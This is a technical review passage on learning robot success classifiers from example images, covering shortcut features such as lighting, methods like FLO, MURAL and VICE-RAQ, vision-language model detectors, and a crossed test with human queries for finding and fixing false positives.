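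Success examples can be mislabelled too. One lamp-off photograph eliminates the task that requires the lamp only if the photograph really shows a success. Suppose the learner allows a 1% chance that any given photograph is mislabelled. After five lamp-on photographs and one lamp-off, the correct, broader task is only 1.6 times as likely as the narrower one. After ten lamp-on photographs and one lamp-off, the narrower task is 19 times as likely as the broader one. The rarer a genuine variation is, the more it looks like an error, so a user who wants the learner to ignore the lamp should include more than one or two lamp-off photographs.

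A learner that uses frequencies, by contrast, tolerates rare errors but learns little from rare correct examples. If one photograph in 200 wrongly shows the mug beside the coaster, the density ratio barely changes. For the same reason, one photograph of the mug correctly placed in a dark room does little to stop the learner from favouring lit rooms.

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the robust version of example-based control would tolerate some mislabelled examples, because its policy is trained to reach many of the examples and would still succeed if a few were wrong. But the policy is also trained to match the examples' proportions, so if 10% of them show the mug beside the coaster, the robot should ideally spend 10% of its time putting it there.

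## How can a learner get by with a handful of examples?

A learner can get by with a handful of success examples if it learns what to ignore from another source. In a small set, some irrelevant features stay the same by chance, and the photographs alone can't show that those features are irrelevant. Researchers have supplied this knowledge through earlier tasks, edited images and models pretrained on large collections of pictures. They have also built classifiers that account for uncertainty in their predictions, which helps a robot search for success but doesn't show which features to ignore.

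### Earlier tasks

Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on many earlier tasks so that five success images would be enough to adapt it to a new one. This is *meta-learning*, in which training on many small learning problems helps a model learn the next one faster. Their method, few-shot learning of objectives (FLO), needs labelled successes and failures for the earlier tasks, but only successes for the new one.

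1. Pick an earlier task and draw five of its success images.
2. Start from a shared set of weights, and take a gradient step that raises the classifier's score on those five images.
3. Test the adjusted classifier on other images from the same task, both successes and failures.
4. Change the shared weights so that the adjusted classifier would have made fewer mistakes, and return to step 1.

Write $g(o;\theta)$ for the classifier's estimate that image $o$ shows success, $\theta$ for the shared weights and $\mathcal L$ for the classification error. For task $i$, with success images $D_i^+$ and test images $D_i^{\text{test}}$, the loop solves

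$$\min_\theta\sum_i\sum_{(o,y)\in D_i^{\text{test}}}\mathcal L\big(y,\,g(o;\theta_i')\big),\qquad \theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\sum_{o\in D_i^+}\mathcal L\big(1,\,g(o;\theta)\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\alpha$ is the step size. For a new task, the learner only carries out step 2.

Step 2 uses no failures, so on its own it could raise the score of every image. Steps 3 and 4 prevent this by finding shared weights from which the same adjustment separates successes from failures. They can also teach the classifier to ignore a feature: if the arm's position never affects the labels in the earlier tasks, five photographs with the arm on the left should no longer make the classifier prefer the left.

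The new task is cheap because the earlier ones weren't.

| Experiment | Earlier tasks | Images per earlier task | Distinct images in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging objects, real arm | 122 | About 25 successes and 45 failures | 5,490 |
| Shaping a rope, simulated | 360 | 30 successes, with failures from other tasks and a shared pool | 11,800 |
| Finding an object, simulated | 100 | 50 successes and 50 failures, plus a shared pool of failures | 10,200 |

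Singh and colleagues used 80 success images for each real-robot task. By that rough standard, FLO needs 75 fewer images per new task, so it would take about 73 new tasks to offset the 5,490 earlier images.

In all three experiments, Xie and colleagues compared FLO with two rewards based on the distance to the nearest of the five examples. One measured distance in pixels, and the other used the compressed output of an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. On 30 new rope shapes, the median error was 0.27 with FLO, 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.59 with the autoencoder. A reward based on the rope's true position gave 0.16. When the robot did badly with FLO, it had often found shapes that the classifier wrongly scored as successes.

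In the navigation task, the agent had to approach a particular object in a 3D game. It succeeded in 77.8% of 45 trials with FLO, compared with 33.0% for pixel distance and 44.0% for the autoencoder. The target objects had all appeared in the earlier tasks, so the trials tested new combinations and layouts but not new targets.

The real arm had to place one object in a given position relative to another, and both objects were new to the classifier. FLO did substantially better than the two distance measures over 20 tasks. Xie and colleagues attribute about half of its failures on single tasks to the planner that chose the arm's movements, and estimate that the planner could have completed at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable reward. Together, those figures imply that FLO succeeded roughly 70% of the time or more.

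In one example, the planner using pixel distance moved the arm to match its pose in a success photograph but did not do the task. FLO could avoid this because its training images showed the arm in random positions. Its most common cause of failure was irrelevant objects that were not in its training images, although about a third of those images included other irrelevant objects.

FLO learns what to ignore from the earlier tasks, in which researchers chose what varied. For the rope, a program moved each shape around the table and gave it one of five colours at random, because Xie and colleagues had decided that only the shape mattered. A user can then photograph five red ropes without teaching the classifier to require red. But a user who wants a red rope can't convey this, since colour never mattered in training.

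Including some earlier tasks in which colour matters would make such requests possible, but would also bring back the need for varied photographs. If colour is irrelevant and random, five ropes will all be the same colour only once in 625 times. Even if colour had mattered in just 1% of the earlier tasks, an ideal learner shown five red ropes would therefore, by the size principle, put the odds at about 6 to 1 that colour matters in this one.

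### Edited and generated images

A designer can also add variation by cropping, recolouring or repainting the photographs and labelling every altered copy as a success. With each edit, the designer assumes that the altered feature is irrelevant, and the learner can't check that assumption. One of Xie and colleagues' tasks was to place a fork to the right of a plate. Mirroring is a routine edit in image recognition, but mirroring those photographs would put the fork on the left, and the copies would still be labelled as successes.

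Recolouring can remove the information that defines a task in the same way. Suppose the robot must put the red mug on the coaster and leave the blue one alone, and the camera's view covers only the coaster. Every success photograph shows the red mug there, while the robot's own images show each mug there 10% of the time. Recolouring then makes every mug in both sets of images red or blue at random.

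| Scene | Density ratio before recolouring | Density ratio after recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| Red mug on the coaster | 1/0.1 = 10 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| Blue mug on the coaster | 0/0.1 = 0 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |

After the edit, the robot earns the same reward for either mug. More photographs wouldn't help, because the edit would recolour those too.

When the judgement is right, edited images can help a lot. The clearest evidence that they help a learned success score comes from Żołna and colleagues, whose discriminator worked with the two extra blocks only when they randomly altered its training images.

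Image generators allow larger edits. *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (2023) used one to paint new objects into selected parts of robot recordings, and applied the edited recordings to success detection as well as to policies. The choice of generator matters because some alternatives often changed the whole image and made it unusable.

Most of the recent evidence is indirect, because it concerns policies that imitate full demonstrations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, asked a person to draw boxes around the relevant objects in one image per task. Pretrained models then found the same objects in all the other recordings and traced their outlines. If $M$ is 1 inside the outlines and 0 elsewhere, $I$ is the original image and $B$ is a generated background, the new image is

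$$I_{\text{new}}=M\odot I+(1-M)\odot B,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The backgrounds came from 500 written templates, mostly of wood and stone surfaces.

Wang and colleagues tested the policies on three real robots while changing the background, lighting and irrelevant objects together. The success rates were 67%, 47% and 60%, compared with 42%, 31% and 34% for the strongest alternative. Part of the gain may come from an extra training objective, which taught the image network to represent each marked object consistently.

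They also found that standard object detectors often failed on robot images. A wrong outline corrupts the new picture, and policies trained on these pictures learned errors like grasping at empty space. In a success photograph, the equivalent error would be painting over the mug and labeling the empty coaster a success.

This method would need some changes to work for a success classifier. *RoboAug* keeps the robot arm in every image because a policy needs it as input, but the arm's pose is often a nuisance feature in a success photograph. It also leaves the pixels inside the outlines unchanged, so a mug photographed by lamplight has the same lighting against every new background.

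The comparison set needs the same edits, so that each generated background is equally common in both sets. Training must then exclude the unedited images. *RoboAug* trains on the originals as well, but here the user's kitchen could still appear only among the successes and the robot's laboratory only among the comparison images, so the ideal score for a finished task in the real laboratory would be zero.

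### A classifier that allows for uncertainty

With only a few examples, an ordinary classifier can become certain too early and score all the robot's attempts near zero. Mixup eased this problem in VICE. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) addressed it with *conditional normalised maximum likelihood*, which bases each attempt's score on how easily the classifier could accept it as either a success or a failure.

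To score a state $s$, the learner adds it to the training data as a success, refits the classifier, and records the probability $p_1$ that the refitted classifier gives to success. It then starts again with $s$ added as a failure and records the probability $p_0$ of failure. The reward is

$$r(s)=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_0}.$$

If $s$ is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label, so both probabilities are high and the reward is near 0.5. If the data contain many similar failures, the classifier can't easily fit a success label to $s$, and the reward is low.

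Suppose the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state, and $s$ appears $G$ times among the success examples and $N$ times in the robot's experience. Adding one success gives $p_1=(G+1)/(N+G+1)$, and adding one failure gives $p_0=(N+1)/(N+G+1)$. The reward simplifies to

$$r(s)=\frac{G+1}{N+G+2}.$$

Take five photographs of the mug on the coaster, all with the lamp on.

| State | Success examples | Robot's visits | Ordinary classifier | Reward $r(s)$ |
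|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster, lamp on | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Mug at the table's edge | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mug beside the coaster | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mug on a shelf, never tried | 0 | 0 | No data | 0.50 |

The reward for each place now falls as the robot visits it more, so the robot has a reason to try places it has rarely visited. A neural network applies what it learns about one state to similar ones, so it can also give higher rewards to unfamiliar states that resemble the examples.

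In seven simulated tasks, including two mazes, three robot-arm tasks and a walking robot, MURAL generally learned faster than VICE. In one maze, VICE based its reward on straight-line distance to the goal, and the agent got stuck behind a wall. With MURAL, the agent explored far enough to get around the wall but visited only about 70% of the maze.

According to Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), refitting the classifier to calculate every score exactly took about four hours per 1,000 steps, or more than a month to train one agent. MURAL uses meta-learning to find weights that adapt to either label in a single step, which makes the calculation about 400 times faster. Unlike FLO, MURAL trains on the current task's data with different labels, so it doesn't use knowledge from other tasks about what is irrelevant.

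The same formula shows why this doesn't produce invariance. A mug on the coaster in the dark has no success examples and no visits, so its reward starts at 0.5. That is better than the zero an ideal density ratio would give, but only because the scene is new. After eight visits to each, the dark scene's reward is 1/10 = 0.1 and the lit scene's is 6/15 = 0.4. With separate estimates for each state, every new position of the lamp or tablecloth earns a reward for novelty, regardless of the task.

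Li and colleagues gave their classifiers measurements instead of images, so they did not test whether the classifiers could ignore changes in how a scene looks. In the robot-hand task, they gave the classifier only the object's position, so they had excluded the hand's pose themselves.

### Showing examples to a pretrained model

A *vision-language model* is trained on large collections of images and text, and can answer questions about a picture. Its training may already reflect that lamps rarely matter in tasks involving mugs. A user can describe the task in words and attach an image of success as a reference, without training a classifier.

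Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, did this with GPT-5.5, which judged whether a simulated robot had turned a tap. Given the task description and the image to judge, it was right 42% of the time. Adding a picture of the scene before the task and another of it afterwards raised this to 100%. The test set had only 20 images, ten successes and ten failures. (A single pass over 20 images can't give 42%, so the figure is presumably an average of several.)

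In those 20 images, the arm's pose was close to its pose in the reference. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 20 images in which the pose differed and nothing blocked the view.

| Arm's pose | Successes judged correctly | Failures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference | 100% | 100% |
| Different from the reference | 20% | 80% |

With a different pose, the model answered "success" for 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so its answers carried no information about the tap. The pose was a nuisance feature, and one reference image wasn't enough to convey that. The model was instructed to ignore the arm's position in several other tasks, but not in the tap task. The test therefore doesn't show whether that instruction would have helped, as more photographs might.

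Liu and colleagues worked around the problem by generating reference images that matched the current scene. They adapted a video generator to each task with three to five expert videos. At the start of every episode, it produced a video of success in that scene, and they used the last frame as the reference. From each promising episode, they showed GPT-5.5 only the frame most similar to the generated successes. Combined with a reward for following the generated video, this method outperformed five other reward models on 12 simulated tasks. But a robot that finishes the task in an unusual pose may still get no credit.

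The obvious next experiment is to show the model several successes with the arm in different poses. No known study from 2025 or 2026 tests whether giving such a detector more success images, or more varied ones, improves its accuracy. Related work also tends to use a single image. *Position* (2026), for example, gave a reward model called Dopamine one goal image per task, taken from the end of a successful attempt.

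More images could even make results worse. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged success from five frames of each attempt. Adding ten frames from a successful demonstration led to worse policies on both tasks tested. The paper suggests that longer inputs make the judgement harder for the model, so the result may not hold for larger models.

Examples also can't supply information the camera doesn't capture. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The models were close to perfect when success depended on an object visibly moving. On assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts, no model scored above 0.60 in *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Guessing gives 0.50.

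A model can instead turn the examples into written rules that a person can read. The main method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* used a second model to rewrite the task instruction until the detector made fewer mistakes on three demonstrations. For pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the new instruction required "a small green dot" near the machine's spout, a detail that was not in the original description. Two more runs on the same task produced rules without the dot. For closing a box, two of the three new instructions required the robot to lift the box off the table.

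The method cut each demonstration into many labelled clips, but the clips still came from only three episodes. It also gave false alarms 100 times the weight of missed successes, which favours narrow rules. For fitting a square nut onto a peg, the rewritten instruction eliminated false alarms on the demonstrations but recognised only 6.7% of successful clips, down from 33.3%.

The rule about the green dot did little harm in the experiment, where the policy for the mug did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. But the rule could fail in a scene without the dot. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* acknowledges that its instructions may overfit if the visual conditions change. It suggests using demonstrations from several camera viewpoints, but doesn't test this remedy.

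## How can a wrong notion of success be detected and corrected?

A user can detect a wrong notion of success by changing one feature of a scene at a time and seeing how much the classifier's score changes, then continuing to check the highest-scoring states while the robot trains. Accuracy on held-out photographs from the same sessions is a poor guide because they contain the same shortcuts as the training set. To correct the classifier, someone has to label the cases it gets wrong.

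### Why held-out accuracy misses shortcuts

The usual check is to set aside some of the labelled images, train the classifier on the rest, and count its mistakes on the images it hasn't seen. Suppose the lamp is on in 95% of the success photographs and 5% of the comparison images. A random split keeps roughly those percentages in both parts, so a classifier that detects only the lamp gets about 95% of the held-out images right.

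Classifiers in real use have similar scores. Luo and colleagues report accuracies of 95% to 99% for those in HIL-SERL, their system for training robots under a person's supervision. These classifiers probably learned the tasks, since the policies trained with them reached 100% success, but the accuracy figures alone couldn't have ruled out that they relied on a shortcut.

Photographs from a new session are a better test, but only if the lamp varies independently of the mug. If the user again turns on the lamp before photographing each success, the new photographs won't reveal the shortcut either.

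### The crossed test

A more direct test is to photograph the task both done and not done, each with and without the nuisance. The user puts the mug on the coaster and takes one picture with the lamp on and one with it off, changing nothing else. Then the user moves the mug off the coaster and takes both pictures again.

The scores are easier to compare as *log-odds*, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because probabilities compress differences near 0 and 1. Moving from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65 to the log-odds, while moving from 0.50 to 0.54 adds only 0.16. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of success examples and comparison images, the log-odds is the logarithm of the density ratio, so the contributions of the mug factor and the lamp factor add instead of multiplying.

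Suppose the four photographs get these scores, with the log-odds in brackets.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off | Effect of the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the coaster | 0.95 (2.94) | 0.40 (−0.41) | 3.35 |
| Mug off the coaster | 0.55 (0.20) | 0.05 (−2.94) | 3.15 |
| Effect of the mug | 2.74 | 2.54 | |

On average, the lamp shifts the classifier's log-odds by about 3.2 and the mug by about 2.6. In VICE the log-odds is the reward, so a robot would get more reward for turning on the lamp than for placing the mug.

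With a cut-off of 0.5, this classifier gets two of the four photographs wrong. Yet it would be 95% accurate on held-out images in which the lamp is on in 95% of successes and 5% of failures. Raising the cut-off, for example to 0.85, removes the false positive, but the classifier still rejects the finished task in the dark. The robot would then learn the narrower task of putting the mug on the coaster with the lamp on.

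The effect may depend on the tablecloth or the camera angle, so one scene isn't enough, but the user can repeat the test in several scenes and average the results. Testing ten nuisances one at a time takes 22 photographs per scene: one pair with the task done and not done, and another pair for each nuisance. Photographing every combination would take 2,048, but testing one at a time can miss a shortcut that depends on two nuisances together.

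The choice of failures also matters. A classifier can easily tell a mug on the coaster from a mug on the floor, which makes the task's effect look large. A mug that overhangs the coaster's edge gives a fairer comparison.

Liu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.5 and different arm poses was close to a crossed test. It showed a dependence on pose that was undetectable in the first 20 images.

### The policy is a test too

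The crossed test covers only the nuisances that someone thought to list. Training a policy can expose others, because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring states whether or not the task is done in them.

If the classifier wrongly accepts one state in 1,000, a held-out set of 200 failures has an 82% chance of containing no such state. In HIL-SERL, the robot that learned to insert a computer's memory card recorded 32,000 transitions. Moving at random, it would meet about 32 wrongly accepted states, and training would then steer it back to them.

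Even ordinary errors matter more during training than in a balanced test. The memory-card classifier was 97% accurate. If it misclassified 3% of successes and 3% of failures, and only 1% of the robot's early states were successes, about three-quarters of the states it rewarded would be failures.

A person checking for this should look at the following:

- The highest-scoring images since the last check, with the scores they had at the time. In VICE, later retraining may lower those scores and hide the mistake.
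- The last frame of each episode that the classifier ended as a success.
- The average score over time, next to a success rate that a person has judged. A rising score without more successes suggests that the robot is exploiting the classifier. (With VICE, the score can also fall because the robot is improving.)
- The scores of successes that a person noticed independently, especially in unusual conditions.

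The last check is necessary because running a policy mostly reveals the classifier's false positives. If the classifier gives a low score to a finished task when the scene is dark, the robot earns little reward for producing that scene, so nobody sees the error.

### Asking a person about high-scoring states

Singh and colleagues built the search for false positives into training. Their 2019 method, VICE-RAQ, adds *active queries* to VICE: at fixed intervals, the robot shows a person an image and asks whether it shows success. The method chooses the highest-scoring state since the last query,

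$$k=\arg\max_t\,\log p(\text{success}\mid s_t).$$

A common alternative is to ask about the states where the classifier is least certain. When tested, this didn't work very well, because the aim was to eliminate false positives rather than to classify every state accurately.

The user supplied 80 success images for each real-robot task. The robot then asked 25 questions while learning to push a mug onto a coaster, 50 while learning to drape a cloth over a box, and 75 while learning to put a book on a shelf. In each task, the user labelled less than half a percent of the robot's steps.

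The table compares the full method with versions that lack one or both of its parts. Each figure is the success rate over ten trials, apparently of a single trained policy.

| Task | VICE with queries | Queries without VICE | VICE without queries | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shelve a book | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

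Queries made the most difference on the mug task, but part of the gap may be due to luck. In a simulation of that task, VICE without queries succeeded in all five training runs with only ten initial examples. On simulated door opening, some runs that used only one of the method's two parts failed, while the full method reached nearly 100% success across all five runs.

It is easy to misread how the queries help. In VICE-RAQ, a "no" changes nothing, because VICE already uses every state the robot visits as a negative. Only a "yes" adds an image to the success examples, so any advantage over plain VICE has to come from those new successes. (In the version without VICE, both answers become training data.)

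The new successes come from the robot's own camera and workspace, so they can reduce a mismatch with the comparison set. Suppose the lamp is on in half of the 80 photographs but in 10% of the robot's images. Adding 75 successes picked at random from the robot's images would lower the share of examples with the lamp on to 31%, and would reduce the lamp's effect on the density ratio from a factor of nine to about four.

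However, the query rule picks the highest-scoring state since the last query rather than a random one. In the crossed-test example, a lit failure scores 0.55 and a dark success scores 0.40. If the robot has produced both since the last query, it asks about the failure, and the "no" adds no information. Asking about a few lower-scoring states as well would help find successes that the classifier rejects.

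The experiments didn't test whether queries correct a dependence on lighting or background. They also didn't compare 25 answers with 25 extra success photographs. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that around 50 queries per run is still a lot to ask of the user.

### What a labelled near miss adds

A *near miss* is a failure that closely resembles success, such as a mug standing just beside the coaster. Labelling a near miss as a failure can rule out tasks that no photograph of success could rule out. The table shows which tasks remain possible after each of two labelled photographs.

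| Possible task | Mug on coaster, lamp off: success | Mug beside coaster, lamp on: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the coaster | Possible | Possible |
| Mug on the coaster and lamp on | Ruled out | Possible |
| Mug on the coaster or lamp on | Possible | Ruled out |
| Mug anywhere on the table | Possible | Ruled out |

No further example of success can count against the last two tasks, but the near miss rules out both. It can't rule out the task that also requires the lamp, because doing so takes an example of success in the dark.

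The robot's own experience usually contains near misses, but they may be rare and they are unlabelled. If one in 1,000 negatives is a near miss, a classifier can accept every near miss and still be 99.9% accurate on negatives. Adding a few hundred labelled near misses increases the training penalty for those mistakes. The label also establishes whether an ambiguous image shows a failure or a success that the robot reached by itself.

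Near misses work best when each is paired with a success. If the user photographs the mug on the coaster and then beside it, with the same lamp, cloth and camera, the classifier can't use those features to distinguish the two pictures. But if the user records all the near misses in one lamp-lit session, the classifier may learn that a lit lamp means failure.

### How current systems collect and repair their labels

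Many real-robot systems now collect labelled failures from the start. For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues typically collect 200 positive and 1,000 negative images by steering the robot through the task, which takes about five minutes. A person marks the positive images by clicking a button when the task is done. *HACTS* (2025) used 200 positives and around 1,000 negatives for closing a bin placed in random positions.

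The 200 positive images in HIL-SERL come from about ten attempts, so each attempt supplies around 20 images of nearly the same scene. The recording takes five minutes, so the images show the room under only one lighting condition. This limited variety may be enough if the robot keeps working in the same place. The system also crops each image to the area that matters for the task, which removes distractions elsewhere in the room. If a classifier still makes mistakes, the team records more examples of its false positives and false negatives.

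*PAKT* uses larger sets, with about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a part that is only partly inserted, sits unevenly or touches the wrong slot. The classifier stays fixed while the policy trains, so the robot can still exploit any false positive that the near misses didn't cover.

Some teams have a person judge success instead of a classifier. In *SLOPE* (2026), an operator does this while the real robot works. Luo and colleagues did the same for a robot that whips a block out of a Jenga tower. This avoids a classifier's shortcuts, but someone has to watch every attempt.

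In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches by using a person's confirmations to update the classifier during training. They tested this on a robot that pushed candy while the scene changed twice. By the end, the original classifier matched the person's labels only about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the updated one matched them about 96% of the time.

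Those figures are balanced accuracy, measured in a single run on images that the classifier may have trained on. They also count a success as a failure if the person didn't confirm it. So the comparison is better evidence that a fixed classifier can fail when the scene changes than that the updated one was 96% accurate.

The update has several safeguards against new errors:

- Only images that a person confirms become positives. The classifier's own verdicts never do, so a false positive can't become a training example of success.
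- Unconfirmed images serve as provisional negatives, with five for every positive.
- A new version must exceed 92% balanced accuracy on a held-out quarter of the data. The system then moves the weights of the working classifier only a tenth of the way toward the new ones.
- Without a person's confirmation, the robot earns a reward only when the score stays above 0.95 for two frames in a row.

The main weakness is that people don't confirm every success, and the ones they confirm may be a biased sample. Suppose a person confirms 90% of successes in the light but only 30% in the dark, where the mug is harder to see. A dark scene that is definitely a success then has a 30% chance of being confirmed, while a lit scene that is only 50% likely to be a success has a 45% chance. A classifier that predicts confirmations perfectly would wrongly rank the lit scene higher. Zhang and colleagues recognise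 this problem, but their held-out check can't detect it because it uses the same labels.

### How reliable are success detectors in general?

Recent benchmarks show how much a detector's accuracy depends on where its test data come from. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model on 52,598 records of robot episodes. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 held-out episodes, all from one model of robot arm.

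Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 other detectors across FailBench's 14 sources. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, so it was wrong about one time in four. These detectors judge a recording against a written instruction instead of a set of success examples, so the error rates don't transfer directly to VICE or RCE. The two studies also used different models and tests, so the gap between 95.2% and 77% doesn't measure the effect of changing the source.

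A comparison within FailBench isolates that effect better. Guardian, a model fine-tuned to detect robot failures, scored 0.74 and 0.85 on the two sources from its own project. On the other eleven sources that allow the comparison, it averaged 0.60, below the 0.64 of the general-purpose model it was built from. All five specialised detectors did worse on average than their base models.

Plain accuracy can hide an even simpler mistake, such as labelling almost every attempt a failure. The detector RoboFAC had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in its test set were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

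Other detectors seem to err by reporting success in unclear cases, which is the more dangerous direction for a reward. The evidence is informal, since Navasardyan and colleagues read a small share of one model's mistakes without a fixed protocol. In one case, the model judged that a robot had picked up grapes because they looked held from one camera, although two other views showed them still on the table.

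Removing irrelevant parts of the picture helped a little. In one experiment, a model first drew a box around the region that would decide the outcome, without knowing whether the attempt had succeeded. Cropping to that box raised Gemini's balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. For another model, Gemma, blacking out everything outside the box raised the score from 0.768 to 0.784. So the background caused some errors, but most remained. Cropping also can't remove irrelevant changes in how the object itself looks, such as lamplight on the mug.

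### A procedure for checking and repairing a classifier

These steps combine the tests and repairs for a classifier that learns from success examples and the robot's own images. No published experiment has tested the whole sequence.

1. **List the nuisances.** Include lighting, background, camera position and the robot's pose, along with anything the user does the same way every time, such as leaving the gripper above the mug.
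2. **Vary each one independently.** Toss a coin for the lamp and another for the blinds, so that neither predicts the other or the position of the mug.
3. **Match the comparison set.** If the lamp is on in half of the photographs, it should also be on in half of the robot's images of the finished task. Putting the lamp on a random timer while the robot practises may be easier than retaking the photographs.
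4. **Run the crossed test.** Use new scenes and failures that look close to success. Each nuisance should barely move the log-odds, and every success should score above every failure.
5. **Add near misses and missing successes.** Label the failures that score too high, including any that the policy finds, and add successes from conditions in which the score is too low. Photograph each near miss alongside a success in the same conditions.
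6. **Retest on fresh photographs.** The pictures that guided the repair can no longer give an independent result. Repeat the test after the policy has trained for a while, and whenever the room, camera or lighting changes.
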